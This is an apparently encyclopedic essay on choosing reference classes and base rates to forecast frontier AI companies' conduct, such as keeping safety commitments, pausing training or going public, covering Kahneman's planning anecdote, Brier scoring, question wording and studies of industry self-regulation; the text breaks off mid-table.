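# Choosing reference classes when forecasting what frontier AI companies will do

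## Reference classes, base rates and the companies in question

Reference class forecasting is a way of estimating how likely an event is from how often it happened in similar cases. The reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to the present one to inform a forecast. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the event happened. For rare events, it is often more convenient to measure the rate per unit of time, such as a company-year (one company observed for one year). If ten firms, each observed for five years, dismissed two chief executives in total, the base rate is two in fifty company-years, or 4% per company-year.

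People outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have good reason to want forecasts of what these companies will do, for example whether one of them will keep a promise about safety testing or halt the training of a model. They see little of the companies' internal deliberation, but they can look up what other organisations did in comparable positions, if they can decide which organisations are comparable.

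### The curriculum team

The standard introduction to the method is a story that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told several times about a mistake of his own. In the 1970s he persuaded Israeli education officials that high schools needed a curriculum on judgment and decision making, and put together a team to write it. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman says the team had met every Friday for about a year, had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and felt it was doing well. He asked everyone to write down, separately, how long it would take to submit a finished draft. Their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

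Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert in curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. After some thought, Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished. He could recall none of the rest taking less than seven years or more than ten. Hoping this team was better, Kahneman asked how it compared with the others, and Fox rated it slightly below average.

Fox had given an optimistic estimate himself a few minutes earlier. He had based it on the details of the case, such as the chapters already written and the number still to go, which Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later named taking the inside view. When he recalled the other teams, he was taking the outside view, forecasting from the outcomes of similar cases. He had already known both sets of facts but had never connected them.

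Kahneman explains that the team erred by extrapolating from its easiest chapters, written when its commitment was probably highest, and did not allow for problems that nobody could foresee. Divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies later slowed the work. Each of these was unlikely, but some setback was likely. Earlier teams had had setbacks of their own, so their completion times already included delays of the kind that Kahneman's team could not predict.

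The team did nothing with the forecast. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* quotes an earlier telling by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in which it "was quietly dropped from active debate". The book took another eight years, by which time the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used it. The earlier telling also puts the implied chance of failure at 50%, where Fox's figure was 40%. It does not explain the difference, but a small upward adjustment for a team slightly below average would account for it. Kahneman recommends this procedure of starting at the base rate and then adjusting for what is special about the case.

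The story is weak evidence for the method, as Kahneman acknowledges. The "survey" was one man's memory, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the result a fluke. Studies that counted cases are better evidence. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) cites a study of major projects in 20 countries in which nine out of ten ran over budget. It also cites experiments in which psychology students gave "realistic" predictions of when they would finish a thesis. About 70% finished later than they predicted, and the average student took 55 days, 22 more than predicted.

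Flyvbjerg and his co-authors attribute cost underestimates partly to honest optimism and partly to deception, since people who want a project approved have reason to understate its cost. The first budget for the Sydney Opera House was seven million Australian dollars, kept low to get the project through before an election; the building cost 102 million. A company's statements about its own plans can be distorted in both ways. Forecasters can avoid adopting the company's optimism, or being misled by any interest it had in making an announcement, if they start from what similar organisations actually did.

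The two terms have since taken on other meanings. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, notes that some writers use "outside view" to mean giving weight to other people's opinions, and that others would drop both terms as too ambiguous. Kahneman's sense is the useful one for forecasting, because it involves counting how often something happened in similar cases.

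### One case, many classes

Kahneman said in a 2023 interview, excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, that Fox's choice of reference class had been "pretty obvious" but that the choice often isn't. Someone predicting a film's success, for example, could look at the director's earlier films or at other films in the genre, and there is no single right answer.

The English logician John Venn described the reference class problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. One case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the definition of probability doesn't determine which class to use. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. These statistics are compatible, and both apply to John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, but they support opposite conclusions about whether he should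 go.

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who held that probabilities are long-run frequencies, proposed in the twentieth century that we use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be consumptive Englishmen who moved to Madeira, if we have data on enough of them. The rule is sensible, but narrowness conflicts with reliability, because every detail that makes the class more like Smith also removes cases from it. The class that matches him perfectly contains only Smith, and his outcome is not yet known.

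For frequentists like Reichenbach, a probability is a frequency in a class, so it changes with the class. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the main alternative definitions of probability don't avoid this problem. The classical interpretation counts equally possible cases, and the count depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The logical interpretation treats probability as the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, so the value varies with the evidence one includes. The propensity interpretation treats probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, and someone has to say which features define the set-up.

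On the remaining interpretation, subjectivism, a probability is a person's degree of belief. Smith's doctor is 60% confident that Madeira will help, apparently without relying on any reference class. Hájek replies that this works only if the theory requires nothing of the doctor beyond consistency, in which case it gives Smith no reason to act on the 60%. If the theory also requires her confidence to reflect the known frequencies, she has to choose between the figure for Englishmen and the figure for consumptives, and the reference class problem returns. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes much the same argument against a proposal to treat medical probabilities as degrees of belief about the individual patient.

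Hájek offers a partial solution. If every probability is conditional on something, then "the chance of benefit, given that he is English" and "the chance of benefit, given that he is consumptive" are different quantities and can have different values without contradiction. This seems right, but Smith still has to decide whether to board the ship, and Hájek concedes that his solution leaves open which conditional probability should guide that decision.

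The reference class problem matters more to a forecaster who makes few predictions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone making predictions about many individuals at once, but cannot solve it for one individual. A hospital with thousands of patients can check which groupings predicted badly. A forecaster of AI companies has only a handful of companies and a few years of history, so her position is much closer to that of Smith's doctor. For such cases, Kahneman advised picking several classes and comparing them, and he thought the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg would agree. The choice of class matters little if the rates are roughly the same, but otherwise the forecaster needs to think further.

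### The companies and their conduct

A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and is now a business under a nonprofit parent. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter requires it to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Google develops its Gemini models through Google DeepMind, which grew out of a London research lab that Google bought in 2014. Meta and SpaceX also train large models, in addition to running their older businesses in social media and rockets.

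Judged by their financial accounts, these companies are ordinary, if enormous, technology firms. On the website for its share offering, Anthropic reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times that of a year earlier. Its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) put the proceeds of the offering at about $93.5 billion before costs. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*, writes that the offering price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. A forecaster who knew only these facts would use large listed companies as the reference class and feel fairly comfortable with that choice.

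The same website describes Anthropic, in language a charity might use, as a company dedicated to securing AI's benefits and mitigating its risks, and the video for investors has a chapter on safety research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also say they have a public mission, and all three companies employ scientists who publish papers, as a research institute does. Governments treat the technology as strategic. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, much as governments have long restricted exports of nuclear and missile technology. Nonprofits, research institutes and weapons programmes are therefore all plausible comparisons.

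OpenAI's plans to go public show how awkward it can be to choose a reference class. The company filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO, a first sale of shares to the public) in June 2026, a week after Anthropic (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). By September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling the present an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). According to Stan (2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*), he gave work on safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) as the reason. In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready in 2027 and that most of its revenue came from business customers (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

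Firms postpone listings fairly often, and they can easily give a creditable reason. If Altman's reason was just an excuse, the episode belongs with other delayed IPOs. If he meant what he said, it belongs with the much rarer cases in which an organisation put off receiving a large sum of money for the sake of its mission. A forecaster can't use the outside view to decide between these readings and has to judge Altman's sincerity from the details, which means taking a partly inside view before choosing a reference class.

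The companies are also not fully separate cases. Alongside its IPO, Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to buyers including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Google therefore owns part of a direct competitor, and a forecaster who counts Google and Anthropic as independent observations has somewhat less evidence than she thinks.

Five kinds of conduct are of most interest to outsiders:

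- keeping a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise that no law enforces;
- a training pause, in which a company temporarily halts the training of one or more models for a stated safety reason;
- changing a safety framework, the company's published rules for testing models and for what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold;
- removing a chief executive, which is up to the governing body (whoever can legally appoint, remove or overrule the managers, be it a board, a nonprofit parent or a trust);
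- going public.

Some things a frontier AI company might do have far more precedents than others. Thousands of firms have listed their shares or replaced a chief executive, and they left dated records. Training pauses have few close counterparts, and some people doubt that older cases can inform a forecast of them at all. The best reference class may also change with the question, even for a single company. Listed firms are a natural class for estimating how often boards dismiss chief executives, but a much less natural one for estimating how often anybody stops work on a profitable technology because it might be dangerous.

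### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so forecasters need some other way to mark it. Most use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give the formula for a yes-or-no question as

b = (f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better.

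Suppose that in June 2026, after the two confidential filings, a forecaster gave a 70% chance that Anthropic would list its shares by the end of the year. It did, so her score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Suppose she also gave OpenAI 70%. If OpenAI stays private through 31 December, as Altman has said it will, that forecast will score (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Her average would then be 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50% to both.

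The score squares the error so that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. If the forecaster believes 70% and reports it, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 100%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse. In general, someone who believes p and reports f has an expected score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when f equals p. If the score used the plain distance between forecast and outcome, she could expect 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%, so she would do better to exaggerate.

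Kučinskas and his co-authors report an average difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.086 on a broad set of questions for superforecasters, people who had proved highly accurate in earlier tournaments. That figure is a poor benchmark for forecasts of rare events. If boards dismiss chief executives in 4% of company-years, a forecaster who knows nothing about any company will average about 0.038 by always answering 4%, compared with 0.040 for always answering 0%. Distinguishing a gap that small from chance would take roughly four hundred independent questions, and there won't be that many about the frontier AI companies for a long time.

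## Stating the question and deciding which past cases count

Nobody can score a forecast without knowing what would have counted as the event. The forecaster needs that definition even earlier, because she has to apply it to past cases to get a base rate. So the work begins with wording, and it goes in this order:

1. Name the act, the actor, the time window and the person who will judge the outcome.
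2. List the candidate reference classes before looking at their rates.
3. Screen each class for whether its cases resemble the present one in the ways that matter.

Collecting and comparing the rates comes after that.

### Wording the question

Metaculus, a forecasting website, wants questions about well-defined facts. Its example of a poor question is "When will the United States collapse?", and it prefers one about the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. "Will OpenAI act responsibly?" is poor for the same reason. "Will OpenAI release a model before publishing the results of its safety tests?" is much better, though the question writer still has to define "release".

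A precise question can still fail to capture what the forecaster cares about. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among the common failures. Suppose a forecaster asks whether a company will withdraw its safety framework, and the company moves the rules word for word into a longer policy document. The framework has technically been withdrawn, but nothing she cared about has happened.

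A forecasting question should define the actor precisely when one organisation sits inside another. A question about Google should state whether a decision by Google DeepMind counts, and a question about OpenAI may need to distinguish its managers from its nonprofit parent.

"This year" could mean the calendar year or the next twelve months, and the rate has to cover the same period as the question. If companies do something in 40% of company-years, and the risk is the same in every month, the chance for a single month is 1 − 0.6^(1/12), or about 4%. In early December, a forecast of 40% for the rest of the calendar year would therefore be too high by a factor of about ten. In practice, the risk is rarely the same in every month. For example, a company that revises its rules whenever it releases a major model is more likely to revise them in a month with a release.

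A forecasting question may also need a judge. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would sell cultured animal products for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, because the terms did not settle what "regularly sell" or even "restaurant" meant, so an arbiter had to decide. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* discusses preparing for such disputes either by writing detailed rules in advance or by stating the general intent and letting a judge fill in the details later. Detailed rules make it easier to apply one standard to old and new cases, which matters a great deal for base rates. But nobody can foresee every case, so it seems sensible to state the intent as well and name a judge who doesn't work for the company.

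The headline also has to match the rules beneath it. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* call for this, with the detail left to the fine print. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a market on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on future events, where many traders lost money because the headline and the rules diverged. The same mismatch can mislead a forecaster who isn't betting, because she may take her base rate from cases that fit the headline while the judge applies the fine print.

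### What counts as weakening a safety framework

"Will the company weaken its safety framework this year?" sounds clear enough until one tries to count past cases. Here is an invented record. Five companies have each had a framework for four years, which makes 20 company-years. In 12 of those years the company published one revision:

- four revisions only tightened rules or tidied the wording;
- three loosened one rule and tightened another;
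- three loosened rules and tightened none, by raising a danger threshold or dropping a required test;
- two changed "we will" to "we aim to" and did nothing else.

In two of the eight years without a revision, a company released a model without running the tests that its framework required.

| Definition of "weaken" | Company-years | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loosens any rule, or breaks one without changing the text | 10 of 20 | 50% |
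| Loosens any rule in the text | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Loosens some rule and tightens none | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| As in the row above, but softer wording alone doesn't count | 3 of 20 | 15% |

The highest rate is more than three times the lowest, even before the forecaster chooses between reference classes. The rate also depends on whether the forecaster counts revisions or years. Eight of the 12 revisions loosened something, so the chance that the next revision will do so is 67%, while the chance that a given year will include such a revision is 40%.

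The best definition depends on the forecaster's purpose. The first suits someone who wants to know whether the company will test its next model properly, since breaking a rule is no better for that purpose than repealing it. The last is better for someone who wants a question that different people will resolve the same way, because a judge can check it by comparing two texts. But it counts only three cases in 20, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 3% to 38%, even if the cases are independent.

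A usable version might read: "Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will the company publish a safety framework that drops a required test or raises a danger threshold, and tightens no other rule, compared with the version in force on 1 January?" The resolution criteria would name the judge and state that softer wording doesn't count and that the answer is no if the company publishes nothing. Forecasters need to classify the companies' past revisions by the same criteria before they can calculate how often such changes happen.

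### Listing the classes and screening them

The reason for listing classes before looking at their rates comes from a 2005 mailing-list argument between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005) quotes Yudkowsky's objection that people who already have a question, and perhaps an answer, will be biased about which cases, and even which class, seem relevant. Hanson disputed most of Yudkowsky's message but accepted that leaving out cases because of their effect on the result can bias that result.

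For the framework question, the list might include earlier revisions by AI companies, firms with voluntary climate targets, nonprofits that amended their missions, and weapons programmes with internal safety rules. A forecaster usually knows some of the rates already, but she can still write the list down, keep the rejected classes on it, and record why she rejected them. Five tests can help her decide which classes to reject.

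The most important test of whether a past case counts is whether the same mechanism produces the act. Metaculus once asked whether Ghislaine Maxwell, then in jail awaiting trial, would be alive on 1 January 2021. According to a comment on Manheim's *Multitudinous outside views*, one forecaster started from the death rate for 58-year-old American women, about 0.3%, and thought a 10% chance of death was implausibly high by comparison. The commenter thought this was a bad starting point, because most of what set Maxwell's risk apart had nothing to do with natural death. Similarly, many chief executives retire or leave for other jobs, and we can learn little from those departures about how often boards force one out.

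Who can stop the act also matters. Managers can often relax a voluntary rule on their own, but if an AI company's board has to approve any change to the framework, cases in which a single manager decided are a poor match. A government can close a weapons programme, or keep it running when its scientists want to stop, but no one has quite that power over an ordinary software firm.

A forecaster should also ask who loses from restraint, and how much. A company that halts a training run may lose revenue and customers to its rivals, and its employees may lose money if they own shares. A university laboratory that halts an experiment loses time, but its funder may keep paying the salaries. Rates of restraint drawn from cases where people had little to lose will probably be too high for an AI company.

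Outsiders may not see the act at all. If firms quietly halt risky projects in 10% of company-years and the public learns of half the halts, the public record will show a rate of 5%. That is the right figure for the forecast if the judge will rely on public evidence and AI companies are about as secretive as the other firms, although it understates how often firms stop. It can mislead when the past cases were easier or harder to see than the act being forecast. For example, outsiders can easily see a change to a published safety framework, but only the staff may know about a training pause.

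The final question is whether the cases were chosen without regard to outcome. Someone who recalls six occasions when scientists worried about a dangerous technology may find that the scientists stopped work in four. But people remember those four partly because the scientists stopped. If there were 60 such occasions in all, and work stopped only in those four, the rate is about 7%, not 67%. A forecaster can avoid this bias by defining the class by something that was true beforehand, such as every firm that had a published target in a given year, and then looking up what each one did.

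Failing a test doesn't always rule a class out. A forecaster can rebuild a badly selected list, or adjust for hidden cases if she has some idea of how many there are. She can do much less about a class whose cases come from a different mechanism. Among the candidates for the framework question, firms with voluntary climate targets fit fairly well because they published a promise that became expensive to keep, they bore the cost themselves, and their managers could change it. Weapons programmes fit poorly because their safety rules are often secret and governments pay for any delay.

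### Cases without precedent

Some people think screening can't help when the event is new enough. In the 2005 exchange, Yudkowsky said no past situation resembled the arrival of advanced AI closely enough to permit an outside view. He argued that the method needs cases that are close to repeated draws from one source, and that it worked for Kahneman's curriculum team because the reference class was obvious.

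Hanson proposed a class anyway: predictions of events that the predictor had said were unlike anything before. Forecasters could count how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky asked why they shouldn't instead use predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson also argued more broadly that inside views are often so bad that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement", and pointed out in support that simple linear models often beat expert intuition. They often do, but the best-known examples involve recurring judgments, such as which students will do well, with plenty of past cases to fit the model to.

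Yudkowsky developed the objection in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. The essay grants that the outside view works for everyday tasks. In one experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. Japanese students who expected to finish an essay ten days early finished one day early, and they said they had finished similar work one day early in the past. Yudkowsky compares such cases to balls from one barrel because the past cases are as similar to the new case as they are to each other, roughly the same forces produce them all, and the same criterion selects them.

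On this view, a class is no guide when the new case differs from its members more than they differ from each other. People then usually play what Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis", in which they propose rival classes and nobody can win. The essay's example is the intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself. One commentator put it in a class with prophecies of a new world, which have allegedly never come true. Hanson put it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and inferred that the economy would next double every week or two. Yudkowsky could have put it with the origin of life. Whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that it resembled their class. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and make weak, vague predictions.

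In a reply below the essay, Hanson denied trying to end the argument and said that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. Outside views rely more on surface features widely known to be useful, while inside views rely more on longer chains of inference about underlying processes. Hanson saw the issue as how well grounded either kind of abstraction is.

Yudkowsky's criterion is strict, but one can apply it to companies. Listed firms differ enormously in size, industry and ownership. If the question is whether OpenAI's board will dismiss the chief executive, OpenAI falls within that variety in most respects, although its nonprofit parent is unusual. The criterion is harder to meet for a training pause. Ordinary firms typically halt a product for safety reasons because someone has been hurt or an inspector has found a defect. A halt over a danger that has not yet appeared differs from those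 cases more than they differ from one another. The objection therefore has little force against forecasts of dismissals or share listings, but considerable force against forecasts of pauses.

One difficulty with the criterion is that it requires some measure of difference. Anthropic's valuation makes it an outlier among listed firms, but that matters only if a company's value affects the act being forecast. A forecaster needs some theory of how companies work to judge whether it does.

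David Manheim, a superforecaster, makes this dependence on theory the main point of *Multitudinous outside views*. To estimate how long Kim Jong Un will live, one could use North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68, or Kim's own family, in which his brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators seem more relevant than either, but the class that fits best, dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Gaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons programme, contains only Kim. Each class comes from a model of what determines the outcome, so Manheim, like Kahneman, advises consulting several classes. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) similarly concludes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because people construct probabilities with models, and different models naturally give different probabilities.

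One reader complained that Manheim hadn't explained how to choose between outside views. A reply in the comments said that in difficult domains a causal understanding should come first. For example, someone who thinks share prices follow a random walk will look for past cases of volatility rather than price, and the exact choice of class then matters less. This is good advice for forecasting companies, where a scholar of corporate boards and a historian of weapons programmes will each bring a favourite class. Using both classes guards against either expert's habits. Adding a class that fails the mechanism test doesn't help, so screening comes before any averaging.

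Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, is among the writers who would drop the terms "outside view" and "inside view", and he wanted people to name the specific method instead. He had noticed people using "outside view" for deferring to experts, extrapolating trends, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting ideas that sound strange. He roughly estimated that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The experiments that support reference classes don't support these other methods, but the shared name makes them all seem equally well supported. A critic replied that people could just say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", and that most intellectuals still neglect such views.

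Using "reference class" in Kahneman's sense avoids most of this confusion, but Kokotajlo's term for weaker comparisons is also useful. He calls a comparison an analogy when there are few past cases or they only loosely resemble the one being forecast. Hundreds of board dismissals are a reference class, for example, while three historical episodes in which scientists paused their work are an analogy. A forecaster who turns those three episodes into a percentage should give it little weight.

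In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class, though they call this "a matter of degree, not kind". In their account, forecasts are more accurate when the process behind the past cases is more similar to the process behind the new one. Coin tosses are at one end of the scale. Car accidents come next, with estimates that might vary by 20% depending on the data chosen, which is accurate enough for an insurer. Geopolitical events are further along. Greece's possible exit from the euro, for example, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor place extinction far beyond these because they think candidates such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build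 a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

They also argue that a good track record can't make such forecasts credible. If two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a probability below 1%, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score.

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't carry over to company conduct. They accept that forecasting methods work in geopolitics, and whether a company will dismiss its chief executive or rewrite a policy this year is a similar kind of question, because identifiable people will or won't do something by a date. The rates are also less extreme, so telling 4% from 0% takes hundreds of questions rather than a trillion. But their argument does apply to forecasts that depend on the catastrophe itself, such as whether a company would stop training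 after its model had escaped control, because no company's history contains enough such catastrophes.

### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

The homework and shopping studies apply less directly here because their subjects were predicting their own work. *The Outside View isn't magic* attributes the failure of such predictions to incomplete models, which people tend to correct with experience, and to bias, which mostly persists. Someone forecasting Anthropic's conduct from outside has an incomplete model but may not share the company's optimism about its own plans, so she might gain less from the outside view than the students did.

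Forecasting tournaments are closer to her situation, because the participants predict what other people will do. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a series of them from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, one of the competing university teams, randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or no training. The training took less than an hour and covered comparison classes (another name for reference classes), averaging, statistical models and common biases. Participants then forecast events such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

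Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the trained forecasters had better average Brier scores than the untrained group in all four years, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. In the first year, the trained group averaged 0.38 and the untrained group 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 2, equivalent to 0.19 and 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale for yes-or-no questions.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the training worked, but not that comparison classes were the reason. In the first year, a separate group learned to examine assumptions, identify causes and imagine best and worst cases. It improved by 11%, about as much as the group taught about comparison classes. The team merged the two courses from the second year, so the later results can't be used to separate their effects.

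More specific evidence comes from the fourth year, when trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. The 580 explanations with "comparison classes" ticked had an average score of 0.17, while those with no box ticked averaged 0.37. The gap is large, but using comparison classes may not have caused all of it, because forecasters chose both their questions and their boxes. Questions with a long, uneventful history are easier to match with a comparison class and also easier to get right.

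Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, distrusted the tick-boxes because people remember their own reasoning badly, so they studied what forecasters had written at the time. On whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote that Kim goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017. The researchers used 200 such explanations to train a program to recognise explanations like the second, and its ratings correlated at 0.52 with those of human readers.

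They applied it to two sets of tournament data. Among 485 paid online workers in 2019, the correlation between using comparison classes and accuracy was 0.18. In the Good Judgment Project data, with 1,948 yearly records of individual forecasters and 69,263 forecasts, it was 0.32. Squaring these correlations shows that the use of comparison classes is associated with about 3% and 10% of the variation in accuracy. In the fourth year, the program's ratings predicted accuracy better than the tick-boxes (0.33 against 0.15).

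These correlations are modest, and careful people may be both more accurate and more inclined to look up past cases. Longer explanations also tended to score higher for comparison classes, although length alone predicted accuracy less well than those scores did. The study supports using reference classes but doesn't help in choosing between them, because the program relied on words such as "year", "last" and "average". It could detect that a forecaster had mentioned past cases, but not whether she had picked the right ones.

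Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four language models from 2024 the same 100 questions with 38 different prompts. Telling a model to begin with the historical frequency of similar events improved its Brier score by 0.011, from a typical level of about 0.21, and telling it to consider several reference classes improved the score by 0.004. Neither result was statistically significant, and today's models are much stronger and might respond differently.

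All of this evidence concerns short horizons. The questions in the 2019 tournament stayed open for 97 days on average, those in the earlier ones ran from several weeks to a little over a year, and the language models' questions all resolved within a month. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose things that rarely change, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but predictability generally falls with time, at a rate that depends on the subject. AI companies change much faster than the list of nuclear powers. Tournament forecasters have shown some skill on questions like whether a company will weaken its safety framework within a year,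 but they haven't shown it on questions as distant as whether the company will still have a framework in 2036.

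## What the behaviour of ordinary firms predicts

Most of the organisations that have broken a public promise, forced out a chief executive or halted a dangerous product were ordinary firms, so this class has the most cases to count. It gives usable rates for how often firms break promises and force out chief executives. It offers examples of firms halting products after accidents, but no rate. Its sales growth figures would have badly misled anyone forecasting Anthropic's growth.

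### Keeping voluntary rules

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. The codes listed more than a hundred management practices, but each firm set its own pollution targets and graded its own progress. The association could expel firms that ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

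King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They added up each plant's emissions of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in that line of business. The firms that joined Responsible Care started out dirtier than their peers and then improved more slowly than the firms outside it. The difference in improvement lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, although that test relies only on the few firms that joined late or left early. They could say with more confidence that membership hadn't sped up improvement.

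King and Lenox asked whether membership changed what firms did, but a forecaster wants to know what a member will do. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so someone who predicted in 1990 that a typical member would pollute less by 1996 would probably have been right, even if the programme did nothing to reduce emissions.

Later studies found that Responsible Care increased pollution but reduced accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership cut accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every hundred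 plants, though a second statistical method gave a much smaller cut of 0.66. The difference between the pollution and accident results may arise because an explosion hurts the firm that owns the plant, while pollution mostly hurts other people. If so, an AI company should be more likely to keep a rule that spares it an outage or a lawsuit than one that mainly benefits outsiders.

The evidence is mixed on whether replacing self-grading with outside checks improves firms' behaviour. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants, and *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* found none on accidents at 1,460 plants. However, *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* reports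 that American factories improved after adopting ISO 14001, an environmental management standard with independent verification. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) pooled 103 studies of 23 programmes and concluded that the rigour of a programme's own rules determines whether its participants improve.

Certification may matter less than what happens to a firm that fails to comply. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Sites were more likely to keep a promise to regulate themselves when government inspectors were closely watching them and their competitors, and less likely to keep it if they had a poor record of obeying the law.

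The American nuclear industry has both inspections and consequences. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and grades their operators, and non-members can't buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls this an unusually effective case of self-regulation. It says the institute once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by leaking damning information to the federal regulator. King and Lenox also contrast the institute with Responsible Care, and note that the regulator ordered a shutdown after one such disclosure.

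AI companies' safety frameworks resemble Responsible Care much more than the nuclear scheme. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), enforcement of such promises depends on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no outside body could object or demand a justification when Anthropic revised its framework in May 2025, in ways that some observers thought weakened it.

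None of these studies says what share of promises firms keep. Corporate climate targets come closer, because many had a number and a deadline. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, traced 1,041 firms that had promised to cut emissions by 2020. By the firms' own reports, 633 met the target and 88 missed it. The other 320 stopped mentioning it. Some of those had replaced it with a more ambitious one, but where Jiang and her co-authors could work out the result from the firm's disclosed emissions, 63% would have missed. One set of firms therefore gives three different rates:

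| Way of counting | Promises kept |
|---|---|
| Leave out the targets that disappeared | 633 of 721, or 88% |
| Assume 63% of the disappeared targets were missed | about 751 of 1,041, or 72% |
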